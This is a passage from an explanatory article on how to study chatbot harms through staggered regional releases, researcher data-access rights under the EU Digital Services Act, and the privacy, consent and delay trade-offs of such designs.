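The number of harmful responses rose, although the rate per conversation fell. These figures are rough because they are based on the assumption that every company's chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, and Mengesha and colleagues give their classification only a 59 percent chance of being right. The figures also measure what chatbots wrote, not what happened to the users. Many of the best-known cases involve teenagers, but the estimates don't separate users by age, so a trial or staggered release should do so.

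Researchers can also use reports in the four-wave design. If users in the first wave complain that the chatbot wakes them at night, the researchers can add sleep problems to their public plan before the second wave starts, then test for them in the remaining regions. This avoids using the same evidence both to identify a possible harm and to test for it.

Official incident reports will be of limited help. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reporting duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to a handful of developers and only the most serious events. Neither law requires the state to publish the reports. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release but doesn't specify how to analyze the data.

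### What the law lets researchers see

The strongest legal right of access is in Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers the very large platforms and search engines that must assess their systemic risks. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organization, is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and will publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

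These requests became possible in practice in October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. The rules list the results of A/B tests among the data that researchers can seek. An outside researcher could therefore ask a large platform for results from the kind of experiment that Change.org never published.

Article 40 also gives researchers a simpler right to data that are already public, such as posts and view counts. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such data too hard to get, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

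The law has two large gaps for anyone studying AI. It covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of a very large platform or search engine, and Article 40 gives researchers access to records but no say over how a company releases a product.

### Cost, privacy, consent and delay

Cost is the weakest objection to a planned release. A lottery costs almost nothing, and the company needs most of the log to run its service anyway. The main expense is paying independent researchers and a board, which is small compared with the cost of developing a chatbot used by millions.

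Privacy is a more serious concern. The four-wave design largely avoids it by using regional totals, which can't show whether the people in hospital had used the feature. Researchers could find out by linking individual records, but that would connect people's chatbot use to their medical history. They could do the linking inside a secure facility that releases only statistics, though a leak would still be very damaging.

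Companies change their products all the time without asking anyone, but people object more when the change is an experiment. In 2014 Facebook faced an outcry after it published a study in which it had altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' feeds without specific consent. Asking everyone for consent can make the sample unrepresentative, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse, as in the ChatGPT deactivation trial. In a regional release, individuals can't meaningfully opt out of the statistics. A reasonable compromise is to announce the lottery publicly, get approval from an ethics board and let anyone turn the feature off.

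Delay is the hardest objection to answer. The average region in the four-wave design waits four and a half months, and if the feature helps people, they go without that benefit while they wait. Frontier Economics raises the same worry about withholding the lung disease device. A provider with an urgent safety fix should release it to everyone at once and accept that nobody will measure its effect precisely. A few months' wait is easier to justify for an optional feature with uncertain effects, but a company that waits alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by imposing the same schedule on every large provider.
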